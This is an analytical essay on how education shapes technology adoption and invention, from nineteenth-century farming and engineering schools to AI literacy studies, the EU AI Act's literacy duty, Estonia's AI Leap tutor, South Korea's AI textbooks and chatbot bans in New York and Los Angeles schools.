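*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) argues that education is most valuable in work that keeps changing. Its evidence came from American farming, where people with more schooling tended to adopt good innovations earlier. An educated farmer could follow the technical journals and tell promising ideas from bad ones, while a farmer who couldn't was prudent to wait until his neighbours had profited from the new method. Nelson and Phelps admitted that some of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could both pay for schooling and raise children who liked to try things.

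Their model has two levels of technology. T is what people would use if good ideas spread instantly, and A is what they actually use. Education, h, determines how quickly A catches up:

(dA/dt)/A = F(h) × (T − A)/A

F rises with education. Suppose the frontier, T, grows at a steady rate g. When the gap is wide, practice improves faster than the frontier and the gap narrows. When it is narrow, practice improves more slowly and the gap widens. Eventually both grow at g, which leaves a constant gap:

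(T − A)/A = g / F(h)

| Growth of the frontier, g | F | Gap | How far practice lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.1 | 20% | 9 years |
| 2% a year | 0.2 | 10% | 5 years |
| 20% a year | 0.1 | 200% | 5½ years |
| 20% a year | 0.2 | 100% | 3½ years |

In the first two rows, doubling F halves the gap and brings each improvement into use about four years sooner. The long-run growth rate stays at 2%. When the frontier moves ten times as fast, practice lags by fewer years, but the gap is much larger because each year brings much more progress.

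Education is also worth more when the technological frontier advances quickly. Doubling F raises the level of technology in use by 9% when g is 2%, but by 50% when g is 20%. If the frontier stands still, everybody eventually catches up and education has no lasting effect. Nelson and Phelps concluded that a society should perhaps invest more in people, relative to machines, when technology is advancing fast.

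In the first equation, practice improves faster when there is more to gain from catching up, which fits Griliches's finding that farmers adopted hybrid maize faster where it was more profitable. But the model has only one kind of technology, so it can't describe a choice between two versions of a technology, or between good and bad uses. It also assumes that F depends on schooling. People may need less schooling to start using a technology that they operate by typing an ordinary sentence than to start using a new system of crop rotation.

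### Schooling, electricity and computers

American schools expanded just as factories were switching to electricity. About 9% of 18-year-olds finished high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940. In *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, Goldin and Katz (1998) found that manufacturing industries that used more capital per worker and got more of their power from purchased electricity paid their production workers more between 1909 and 1929, and employed better-educated ones in 1940.

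This shows that new machinery and schooling went together, but either could have encouraged the other. Factory owners with complicated machines wanted workers who could read a manual, and a supply of such workers made the machines easier to install. Goldin and Katz's 2008 book, *The Race between Education and Technology*, is mostly about who gains from new technology. They argue that it raises demand for educated workers, whose wages pull further ahead of everyone else's when schools and universities don't produce enough of them. They attribute much of the rise in American graduates' relative pay after 1980 to slower growth in the number of graduates. In their account, computers spread despite this slowdown, and education determined how widely people shared the benefits.

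In *Should the Personal Computer Be Considered a Technological Revolution?*, Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2010) compared American cities between 1980 and 2000 and found that education affected adoption itself. Firms adopted personal computers more intensively in cities that started with plenty of graduates, where graduates were relatively cheap to hire. Graduates' pay relative to other workers then rose most in those cities.

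Graduates' wages in 1980 help to rule out the possibility that computers simply went where employers were already competing for graduates, since that competition should have made those wages high. Educated cities may still have differed in other ways, such as how ambitious their firms were.

The pattern seems to hold for generative AI at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, cites German research in which education and the complexity of people's jobs were the strongest individual predictors of AI use. Educated people do more of the desk work that a chatbot can help with, so part of the difference must come from their jobs. The same study cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that workers use AI substantially more when their employer provides it and encourages them to use it, and that employers' restrictions are a leading obstacle for people who don't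 use it. Employers can change these policies much faster than a country can educate a generation.

### What engineering schools achieved

Years of schooling are a crude measure because they count legal and engineering training alike. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2022), in *Engineering Growth*, counted engineers in American counties in 1880. They estimate that a county with one standard deviation more engineers is about 16% richer today. Because engineers might have moved to counties that were about to grow rich, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo also used the land-grant colleges, which the federal government began to finance in 1862, to isolate the effect of training. This makes the estimate more convincing, but the colleges also taught farming and did research, which could have raised incomes too. Income today is also an indirect measure of which machines people adopted in the nineteenth century.

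Toivanen and Väänänen (2016), in *Education and Invention*, studied how engineering degrees affect patenting in Finland, using the distance from people's homes to the nearest technical university, which affected who became an engineer. They found that an engineering degree made people more likely to patent, and estimated that three new technical universities had raised the number of US patents by Finnish inventors by 20%. This is good evidence that universities can increase the supply of inventions, although many patents never become products that anyone buys.

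University courses are often out of date. Biasi and Ma (2022), in *The Education-Innovation Gap*, compared the text of 1.7 million course syllabuses with that of 20 million academic articles. Their measure is roughly a syllabus's similarity to older research divided by its similarity to recent research. Selective and well-funded universities taught newer material, as did lecturers who were active researchers. Students at universities with more up-to-date courses were more likely to finish a PhD, produced more patents and earned more.

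Those universities also admit stronger students, so the newer material may explain only a little of their success. A large gap isn't always a fault. A first course in calculus should teach mostly old material, and a course on this year's software may be worthless by graduation, as Belic and Maheshwari warn about AI tools. The gap is more worrying in a subject such as computer security, where last decade's methods can be dangerous. Updating a course also reaches only new graduates, who replace a small part of the workforce each year.

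### Can the supply of skills change what companies invent?

So far, education has mainly affected how fast technologies spread. The economist Daron Acemoglu's theory, set out in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998) and *Directed Technical Change* (2002), is that education also affects which technologies are developed.

A company that develops a tool cares how many people could use it. If the number of graduates rises, tools for graduates have a larger market, so companies develop more of them. But there is a force in the other direction, because goods made by scarce workers fetch high prices, which makes it attractive to develop tools for those workers instead. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. In the simplest version of the model, where H is the number of graduates and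 L the number of other workers:

technology for graduates relative to others ∝ (H/L)^(σ − 1)

graduates' pay relative to others' ∝ (H/L)^(σ − 2)

For example, suppose the ratio of graduates to other workers doubles and σ is 1.5. Before companies develop new tools, graduates' relative pay falls by 37%. The new tools then improve graduates' technology by 41% relative to other workers', and the fall in their relative pay shrinks to 29%. If σ were 2.5, the new tools would raise graduates' relative pay to 41% above its original level.

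Most estimates for the United States put σ between one and two. In this version of the model, values in that range mean that training more graduates shifts invention towards technologies that complement their skills, but not by enough to raise their pay relative to other workers'.

Acemoglu argued that a larger supply of graduates encourages firms to develop technologies that use their skills, and he used this theory to explain American wages. The number of graduates grew quickly around 1970. Their relative pay fell during the decade, then rose sharply as computers spread through offices. This sequence fits the theory, but Goldin and Katz can explain much of the later rise without it, and the army and the space programme had paid for computing long before most of those graduates started work.

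Norway provides a better test because the state opened new colleges there in the 1970s. Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2022) studied the municipalities that received them in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*. A larger supply of skilled workers should, by itself, have lowered their wages. Instead their wages rose, as did their productivity and local spending on research and development. This is what one would expect if firms had switched to methods that suited their new employees, although a new college could also attract business in other ways. Most of those firms were probably choosing among existing technologies, so the study is better evidence of which version of a technology people adopt than of what they invent.

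In 1961 Italy let students from technical high schools enrol in university science and engineering degrees, which had largely been closed to them. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2020), in *Scientific Education and Innovation*, found that the degrees changed the fields in which these students later patented. They also found that some of the ablest used their degrees to enter professions where people rarely patent, so widening access didn't simply produce more inventions.

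An education ministry could influence technology even without a technology policy. If a country trains many more nurses, for instance, selling tools for nurses becomes more profitable. But the ministry has little control over which tools companies make, and one small country's graduates will hardly affect the decisions of a company that sells worldwide.

### Do engineers decide which countries gain?

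In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it throughout the economy, even if the country didn't invent it or doesn't dominate the industry that makes it. This requires what he calls skill infrastructure, a broad supply of competent engineers and the institutions that train them and standardise their methods. A few brilliant laboratories can't replace it, because ordinary firms can't hire from them.

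Ding compares three periods. In the first industrial revolution, Britain had many mechanics who could adapt machines to new uses. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by training large numbers of mechanical engineers and applying machine tools across many industries. A century later, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States trained far more software engineers and computerised more of its economy. Ding applies the same reasoning to AI and, using figures from the early 2020s, finds that many more universities in the United States than in China could train AI engineers to a reasonable standard.

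Ding disputes an older theory, which Modelski and Thompson defend in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), that countries rise by dominating the most important new industries. His cases, especially Japan, are a serious problem for that theory. But they don't show that training was decisive, because other explanations fit the same events. Japan's challenge ended with a property and stock market crash. In America's case, the economic historian Gavin Wright stresses abundant minerals, and the huge domestic market must have helped too.

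Stephen Broadberry found in a 1998 study that Germany and the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and becoming more productive in services, with manufacturing contributing little. If he is right, machine tools can't have been the main reason they overtook Britain, even if American colleges produced many mechanical engineers.

Whether education helped Britain industrialize depends on whether apprenticeship counts as education. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared English counties and found that industry grew where wages were low and mechanical skills were common, while literacy explained very little. This supports Ding's view that practical skills are important, but English mechanics mostly learned them as apprentices in workshops. A government that followed this example would fund workplace training as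 well as universities.

Even if Ding's theory is fully correct, it shows only that an education ministry can influence how quickly its own country benefits from a technology. The theory offers no way to keep a technology out, and it would be little help to a government that wanted to slow AI down.

### Do people who understand AI want it less?

General education and knowledge of a particular technology can have different effects. Across seven studies, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed for the paper at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

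In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. The options ranged from not using it to handing in its work unchanged. Students with lower scores were willing to give it more of the work, but the difference was modest, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation in test scores.

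Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more interested in it because they are in awe of it. A chatbot that can write a love poem seems magical to someone who doesn't know how it works, and this makes it appealing. In a survey of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI also thought it less capable and feared it more, so neither confidence in the technology nor indifference to its dangers explains their interest.

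The last study tested this explanation by asking people to rate how far they would prefer an AI to a human for ten different jobs. People who knew less about AI were keener on using it for jobs that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, while those who knew more were keener on using it for jobs such as checking a news story's facts. If this is right, teaching people about AI could change what they use it for more than whether they use it.

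*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyses the study that asked 401 people which AI tools they had used in the past six months. For image generators, website builders, health apps and productivity tools, each extra standard deviation of knowledge was associated with 32% lower odds of having used the tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance, although it became statistically significant with the original study's control variables. So people who knew less had tried more kinds of AI tool, but it is doubtful that they used writing assistants much more.

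Careless answers could explain part of this. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and will also claim to have used a sleep app or a website builder. Since most people had never used these, random answers would create a false link between low scores and use, strongest for the least popular tools. The survey screened for inattention at the start, so careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

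More importantly, Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew and didn't teach them anything. People who know more about AI may differ in other ways, such as being more sceptical in general. The researchers say future work should test the effects of AI lessons. For now, their results are a reason to doubt the Council of Ontario Universities' assumption that AI literacy will accelerate adoption, but they don't show that literacy would slow adoption.

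### Can a course change how people use AI?

How students use AI seems to affect what they learn from it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them without it. Students with access to AI scored higher immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. More motivated students may be more likely to ask for tutoring, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of access. Tutoring is still a sensible use for teachers to encourage, if they can persuade students to choose it.

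*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a chatbot during a science task, though the paper claims only a short-term effect. The workshop focused on practical skills, such as writing better prompts and challenging poor answers, because pupils who question other explanations well may not question a chatbot's fluent answers. The paper recommends observing what pupils do as well as asking them about it.

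Questionnaires can make a course look better than it is. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants scored 55.2 points on an AI literacy questionnaire, compared with 51.4 for a comparison group, and the biggest gain was in understanding data. But the two groups' answers barely differed on questions about recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them or how it might influence them.

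*Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) found that students in university courses said they had improved, but their demonstrated performance stayed flat on every measure, including three factual questions. The study was so small that it could have missed a useful effect. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports that, in a comparison of two economics classes, guided use of AI raised students' engagement and confidence but not their marks.

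Students who know more about AI may rely on it just as much as those who know less. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) surveyed about 380 students and found that the more they relied on AI, the more original they thought it made their writing. This link was slightly stronger among students with higher AI literacy. Dependence on AI was also linked to inflated confidence, but slightly less so among these students. Literacy's influence on these links explained less than 1% of the differences between students.

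### Teaching people to think before they ask

Another approach is to teach general reasoning and hope that people apply it when they use AI. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues tested this with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan (*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, 2026). Some classes played a short game that taught them to spell out chains of cause and effect, explain why each link works and say what would prove it wrong. Others played a version without the teaching. In each group, only some classes could use ChatGPT for the next task.

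All the students then wrote up to 180 words advising the university's shop on how to sell more merchandise to alumni. Master's students marked the answers from 1 to 5. Students with neither the training nor ChatGPT scored about 2.1, and access to ChatGPT added almost 0.9. The reasoning training did not raise the score and may have lowered it slightly.

But the training did change what students wrote. They explained mechanisms more often, by about half a standard deviation, and were much more likely to say when their idea would fail. Their ideas were also more varied, and ChatGPT didn't cancel this effect. The markers gave lower scores to answers with these features and to unusual answers. In Bocconi's own account of the trial, *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Renda asks whether universities and companies are assessing the right skills.

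But the unusual ideas may have been worse. ChatGPT also brought students' answers closer to the advice of a marketing professor and the shop's manager, while the training did not. Nobody tried the ideas in the shop, so the trial can't show whether more varied ideas would have sold more sweatshirts.

Students kept using the method with ChatGPT open in another tab, which is encouraging. However, they wrote their answers immediately after the training, and the researchers had told them to use what they had learned, so it is unclear whether they would use the method unprompted a month later. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers randomised 13 whole classes, with only three or four in each condition. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, although the results for the reasoning training do little to promote it.

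Asirvatham and colleagues can't tell whether students with ChatGPT learned anything about marketing or just handed in better work. A university that wants graduates to judge an AI's answers needs to know which, and to find out it would have to test students later without the chatbot, as Contractor and Reyes did.

### Europe's duty to teach staff about AI

The European Union made AI literacy a legal duty before there was much evidence about how to teach it. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally to ensure, as far as they could, that their employees and others working on their behalf understood AI well enough. It left the teaching of pupils to national governments, some of which have their own AI programmes in schools.

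The duty lasted less than 18 months in that form. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission proposed to remove it from companies and only have the Commission and member states encourage literacy. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty but reworded it as a duty to support literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adopted this version, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

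Organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy. Under the new article, they don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers said a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, so companies must still make an effort but aren't answerable for the outcome.

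Parliament had also wanted governments to promote AI literacy in the wider population, according to its summary of the amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final article directs governments to help organisations train their staff but contains no similarly broad provision for the public. It may therefore make some employees more careful with AI, but it does little to create the informed voters Harding's plan depends on.

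The change is a smaller loss than it sounds, because the original article didn't define a sufficient level of AI literacy precisely enough to measure. Under the new one, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, is to recommend common objectives. If the Board recommends a number of training hours, companies can comply by showing staff a slide presentation. It could instead recommend that companies check whether staff catch an AI's mistakes more often after a course than before it.

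## What happened when school systems adopted AI, or banned it?

School systems have found it easier to give pupils a new technology than to get them to use it as intended. Estonia offered an AI tutor to about 20,000 students, and about one in six used it each week in late 2026. South Korea built AI into its school textbooks, but most pupils in the schools that adopted them never logged in. New York and Los Angeles have each banned chatbots from schools twice, though pupils can still use them at home.

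### Computers before chatbots

Estonia's Tiger Leap programme brought computers and internet connections to schools in the late 1990s. When the country announced its AI programme in 2025, one of the new programme's backers claimed that Tiger Leap had started "e-Estonia", the country's system of online public services, according to THE Journal's *Estonia to Roll Out ChatGPT Edu for all Secondary Schools* (2025). The claim is hard to check because every school got the computers, which leaves no comparison group, and because other changes may have contributed. Estonia also introduced digital identity cards, and its banks and telephone companies paid to train about 100,000 adults in basic computing. In To Vima's *Μαθήματα από την Εσθονία για την εποχή της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), Emanuele Bardone, a professor of educational technology at the University of Tartu, says the first leap was about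 hardware, whereas the issue now is how pupils learn.

Peru provides better evidence about hardware. One Laptop per Child, an American non-profit, designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries, and Peru was one of its largest customers. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017) studied about 320 rural primary schools, some of which were chosen at random to receive laptops. After fifteen months, the laptops had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. Pupils used computers much more at school and at home, but they did no better in maths or language tests. A follow-up by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, *Laptops in the Long Run*, used school records up to 2016 and found that the laptops had made pupils better with computers but no more likely to finish school or go to university. Teachers had made little use of the laptops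 in class.

Peru's laptop programme increased pupils' access to computers and their use of them, but it didn't improve what they learned. A laptop doesn't tutor pupils, so the result doesn't show that AI will fail too, but it is a good reason not to judge an AI programme by how many accounts it hands out.

### Estonia offers its students a different chatbot

Estonian students adopted AI before their schools did. Among upper-secondary students surveyed in early 2024, 90% had used it for their studies, while 47% of teachers surveyed ten months later had never used it at work, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the country's teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht. A national programme could still offer students another version of AI and try to change how they used it, but it was too late to decide whether they would use it.

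Estonia's president announced the programme, AI Leap, in February 2025. The original plan, described in Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), was to give both students and teachers AI tools that September. Teachers had free premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025, as well as lectures and groups in which they compared what worked in their own classrooms. Students had to wait until late January 2026 because, according to Apolitical, a website for public servants, schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until an amendment in December 2025. Students could still use ordinary chatbots in the meantime, so the delay affected only their access to the version designed for learning.

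That version, an app called ITI, runs on ChatGPT, and OpenAI built it with researchers from Tartu. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, ITI asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas the ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as getting students to explain their reasoning and notice their own mistakes, and the developers adjust the app when it doesn't meet them. ITI replies only in Estonian except in language lessons, and OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the conversations.

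Of Estonia's 156 upper-secondary schools, 154 joined AI Leap. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26*, by the programme's head (Visak, 2026), reports that in May about 12,400 of the 19,700 students invited had opened an account and 5,700 used it at least once that month. That was 46% of students with accounts but only 29% of those invited. AI Leap had aimed for 80% to open an account and 60% of those to use it each month. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) announced that its education product "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, which was true only of the number with access.

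Use doesn't seem to have grown since. *TI-Hüpe otsib kahe miljoni euro eest koolide AI-rakenduse edasiarendajat*, a November report from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, puts the number of weekly users at about 3,200, or one in six students with a licence. There were more than 3,500 in March. The foundation that runs AI Leap considers the result respectable for a trial period.

### Why students prefer the ordinary version

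Students mostly complain that ITI asks too many questions. In ERR News' *AI Leap project lead*, an interviewer tells Visak that when he asked the app for the novelist Eduard Vilde's pseudonyms, it asked why he needed them. Visak accepts that the app should sometimes just answer. Students who filled in a survey that spring rated the app 3.07 out of five, below the target of 4.2. 20% were keen to recommend it, and more than twice as many were unenthusiastic.

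Only 182 students took part in that survey, but other evidence is consistent with it. Students interviewed by the news site Delfi said they went back to ordinary ChatGPT because it answered faster. Kivi (2026) interviewed seven maths teachers for *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas*. They said that students used AI widely, often just to get the answer, and that few had adopted ITI.

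Some schools also had more basic difficulties. A participant in AI Leap's student programme visited five schools and interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers for Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), and was most surprised by how much the schools differed. In some of them, people didn't even know how to create an account.

In August, Visak wrote in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*, about the first year, that active users mostly use the app for learning or for a mixture of purposes. This is encouraging, but students who only wanted quick answers had probably stopped using the app by then. The finding also doesn't show how active users use other chatbots, and a student could work through one problem with ITI and have ChatGPT do the rest.

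It is hard to steer students towards a better chatbot when the old ones remain free and easy to get. Governments replaced CFCs by making them unavailable, but Estonian schools can't remove ChatGPT from students' phones. They can only make ITI more attractive. One way to do that is to have it answer more readily, but that would make it more like the chatbots it is supposed to replace.

AI Leap may have had more effect on teachers. In spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers in its survey used AI at work. Many of them would have started without the programme, as people in other jobs did. Their teaching changed less over the year:

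| What teachers had done | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed homework because of AI | 66% | 71% |
| Directed students to use AI tools | 64% | 68% |
| Changed how they give feedback | 43% | 48% |
| Changed how they assess students | 29% | 31% |

The two surveys had 1,117 and 880 respondents, so changes of a few points could partly reflect who replied. Two-thirds of the teachers changed their homework before students got ITI, so they must have been responding to something else, such as their training or the ordinary chatbots that students already used.

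The figures for teachers' own accounts are confusing. Apolitical reports 3,523 weekly users in March, slightly more than the number of teachers who had activated an account. It may have double-counted people who used both ChatGPT and Gemini. Visak reports 2,113 monthly ChatGPT users in May.

### Does a chatbot that asks questions help?

The idea behind ITI has some support. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils who practised without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave teacher-written hints instead of answers scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam as those who practised without AI.

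The careful version, which gave hints, largely avoided the harm but produced no lasting benefit. Unlike Estonian students, the pupils couldn't switch to the ordinary chatbot during the lesson when they got tired of hints.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a more positive result from a trial by Google and Eedi, a maths teaching platform, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Some pupils chatted with human tutors, while others got messages that Google's AI tutor drafted and human tutors checked before sending. Pupils helped by the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by people alone. The trial was small, the companies were testing their own product, and the result provides little evidence about apps whose messages nobody checks.

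Changing the chatbot may work better than telling students how to use it. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto, some with ChatGPT alone, some with ChatGPT and brief written advice on using it to learn, and some without AI. Neither ChatGPT group did detectably better or worse on a later test than the students without AI, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. But a page of advice is a weak form of teaching, and the study session lasted only about 35 minutes.

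### OpenAI's part in the Estonian trial

AI Leap should eventually provide much better evidence. The University of Tartu is working with Stanford University and OpenAI on a randomised trial of ITI, led by the neuroscientist Jaan Aru. The researchers combine chat logs with standardised tests and track students' motivation, persistence and learning strategies. Visak says more than 9,000 students are taking part, but OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives nearly 20,000, roughly the number invited to use the app.

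OpenAI supplies the app and also helps measure whether it works. With Tartu and Stanford, it developed tools that identify moments in a conversation when a student could learn something, grade how well each one went, and track how the student's behaviour changes over several months. Students also take established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking inside ChatGPT.

OpenAI developed these tools after an earlier trial with over 300 American college students had mixed results. Students who could use ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students using ordinary online resources, but the difference in neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI concluded that exam scores were too narrow a measure. A commentator in Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure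 to show that its product works.

The suspicion is reasonable, but so is OpenAI's argument. If ITI makes students more persistent, an exam a week later could miss it. But a trial with a dozen measures could also find an improvement in one of them by chance, and the company could advertise that one. The researchers could prevent this by naming their main measure before they see the data and including an ordinary exam, marked by people who don't know which students had the app. It also helps that Aru works for a university and that OpenAI has promised to publish the findings.

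A more ordinary problem is that low use makes gains harder to detect. Suppose ITI raises the scores of students who use it by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a good result for a school programme. If only 29% of students use it, the average gain among everyone offered it is about 0.06 standard deviations. A trial that randomly split 9,000 students into two equal groups could just about detect this. A trial that randomised whole schools probably couldn't, because students in the same school tend to have similar scores. National access also makes it harder to find a comparison group, though the researchers could randomly assign students different versions of the app.

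In August, Visak wrote that there were no grounds yet to say ITI had improved learning, and that he expected the first substantial answers at the end of the year. In November, Aru discussed the programme in *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, a report in the local newspaper Kuulutaja, but gave no results. He said that a tool that makes students think step by step supports learning better, even if students don't prefer it. According to AI Leap's timetable, the full results of the impact study will appear in the 2027–28 school year.

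### Twelve risks and an expiring contract

The foundation behind AI Leap also paid the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to examine what could go wrong. A working group interviewed the people involved, studied the app and described 12 risks, which TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* divides into three areas:

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Education | The app doesn't support the goals of Estonian education; it makes assessment less reliable and cheating more normal; it weakens teachers' relationship with students; it tires teachers out; schools can't meet their legal duties |
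| Society | The app is poorly grounded in Estonian language and culture; it conveys values that conflict with the country's own; students treat it as a person and withdraw from other people |
| Technology and governance | Outsiders get hold of students' data; the supplier raises its prices; the service fails; an Estonian-built replacement turns out worse or less secure |

These are scenarios, not harms that have already happened. Margit Sutrop, who led the work, argues in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* that the greatest risks come from how people use the technology and from political choices. That seems only partly right, since several of the twelve scenarios depend on a foreign supplier.

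Sutrop complains that teachers don't have enough insight into how students learn with the app. This will be hard to fix, because AI Leap is seeking a new supplier on the condition that schools, teachers and administrators can't see what students write. Students may be more honest if their teacher can't read their chats, but then the teacher can't tell who is struggling or who has stopped thinking for themselves.

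AI Leap needs a supplier because its contract with OpenAI ends in February 2027. It is offering up to €2 million, plus tax, for a service that runs until August 2028 and can expand to 42,000 students and 19,000 teachers. A short contract protects Estonia against lock-in, and the criteria for good tutoring should still be useful with another company's model. But if OpenAI loses the contract, the app tested in the trial will no longer exist in quite the same form.

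The programme has expanded to vocational schools and to teachers of younger pupils. It won't buy accounts for the younger pupils, although Visak says in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea wanted every school to use AI. In January 2023 its education ministry announced digital textbooks that would track each pupil's progress and adjust the exercises to suit, starting in 2025 with subjects such as maths and English. The government hoped the textbooks would also reduce families' dependence on expensive private tutors.

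State auditors later found that the ministry had made this decision in seven internal meetings, without asking pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* summarises the auditors' report, published in December 2025. The ministry ran no pilot. It invited publishers to submit textbooks in August 2023 but didn't give them key technical standards until that December, so they had to redesign systems they had already started building. In November 2024 it was still telling local education offices that the textbooks would be compulsory. Two months later, as opposition grew in parliament, it let schools choose whether to use them.

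About 30% of South Korean schools adopted AI textbooks, and the choice was partly political. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education* reports that 98% of schools in conservative Daegu used the textbooks for at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong. Teachers across the country felt unprepared, and 98.5% of the 2,626 teachers in a union survey called the training insufficient.

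Few pupils at the schools that adopted the textbooks used them regularly. Between March and May 2025, an average of only 8.1% of pupils in the participating schools used them on more than ten days, and 60% never logged in. If those schools were of average size, regular users made up between 2% and 3% of all the pupils the ministry had hoped to reach. The auditors also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at participating schools, and 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that the textbooks were little more than digital copies of the paper ones.

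In August 2025 parliament stripped the textbooks of their legal status as textbooks, which ended financial support for schools' subscriptions. Politics clearly played a part, since the new ruling party had passed a similar law before and an acting president had vetoed it. But pupils were already ignoring the textbooks months earlier. Uncertainty about the textbooks' future may have discouraged some teachers from learning to use them, though it doesn't explain why so many saw no benefit.

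The government had allocated at least 533.3 billion won (about $385 million) to the project in 2024 alone, according to *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025). Publishers invested an estimated 800 billion won, expecting the textbooks to be mandatory. The ministry estimated that annual subscription fees would rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to more than a trillion in 2028. A pilot in a few dozen schools could have revealed the teachers' main complaint before anyone had spent most of this money. The project illustrates why Collingridge advised making mistakes while they are still small, although schools could at least go back to paper textbooks.

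Estonia avoided several of South Korea's mistakes. It trained teachers before giving students the app, tested the app with about 900 students and spent only €4 million in the first year, half of it from companies and private donors. Only a minority of students used the app, but this was a larger share than South Korea's programme reached, though the two countries measured use too differently for an exact comparison.

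### New York and Los Angeles ban chatbots twice

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT from its schools in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. By May, New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace the technology, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said he was considering a more permissive policy.

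These bans had little measurable effect. They lasted only months, and pupils could still use ChatGPT to write essays on a phone or a home computer.

Both cities returned to restrictions in September 2026. New York had proposed in March to leave most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers, but parents and teachers objected so strongly that the chancellor admitted the draft had "missed the mark" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The final policy was much stricter, which is good evidence that their objections changed it.

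New York's one-year moratorium stops pupils using generative AI directly from pre-school through eighth grade, when they are about 13 or 14. It covers around 600,000 children (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*). Up to 50,000 older pupils can use a few approved tools in five pilot programmes, with no more than five classes per school. Other older pupils get AI literacy lessons twice a year, although the evidence that such lessons change behaviour is limited. The city also bans companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, for pupils of every age. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons.

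Los Angeles announced its own one-year halt the same day, surprising some of its officials. The halt blocks generative AI on the devices of all roughly 378,000 pupils, including those in high school, while the district writes a longer-term policy.

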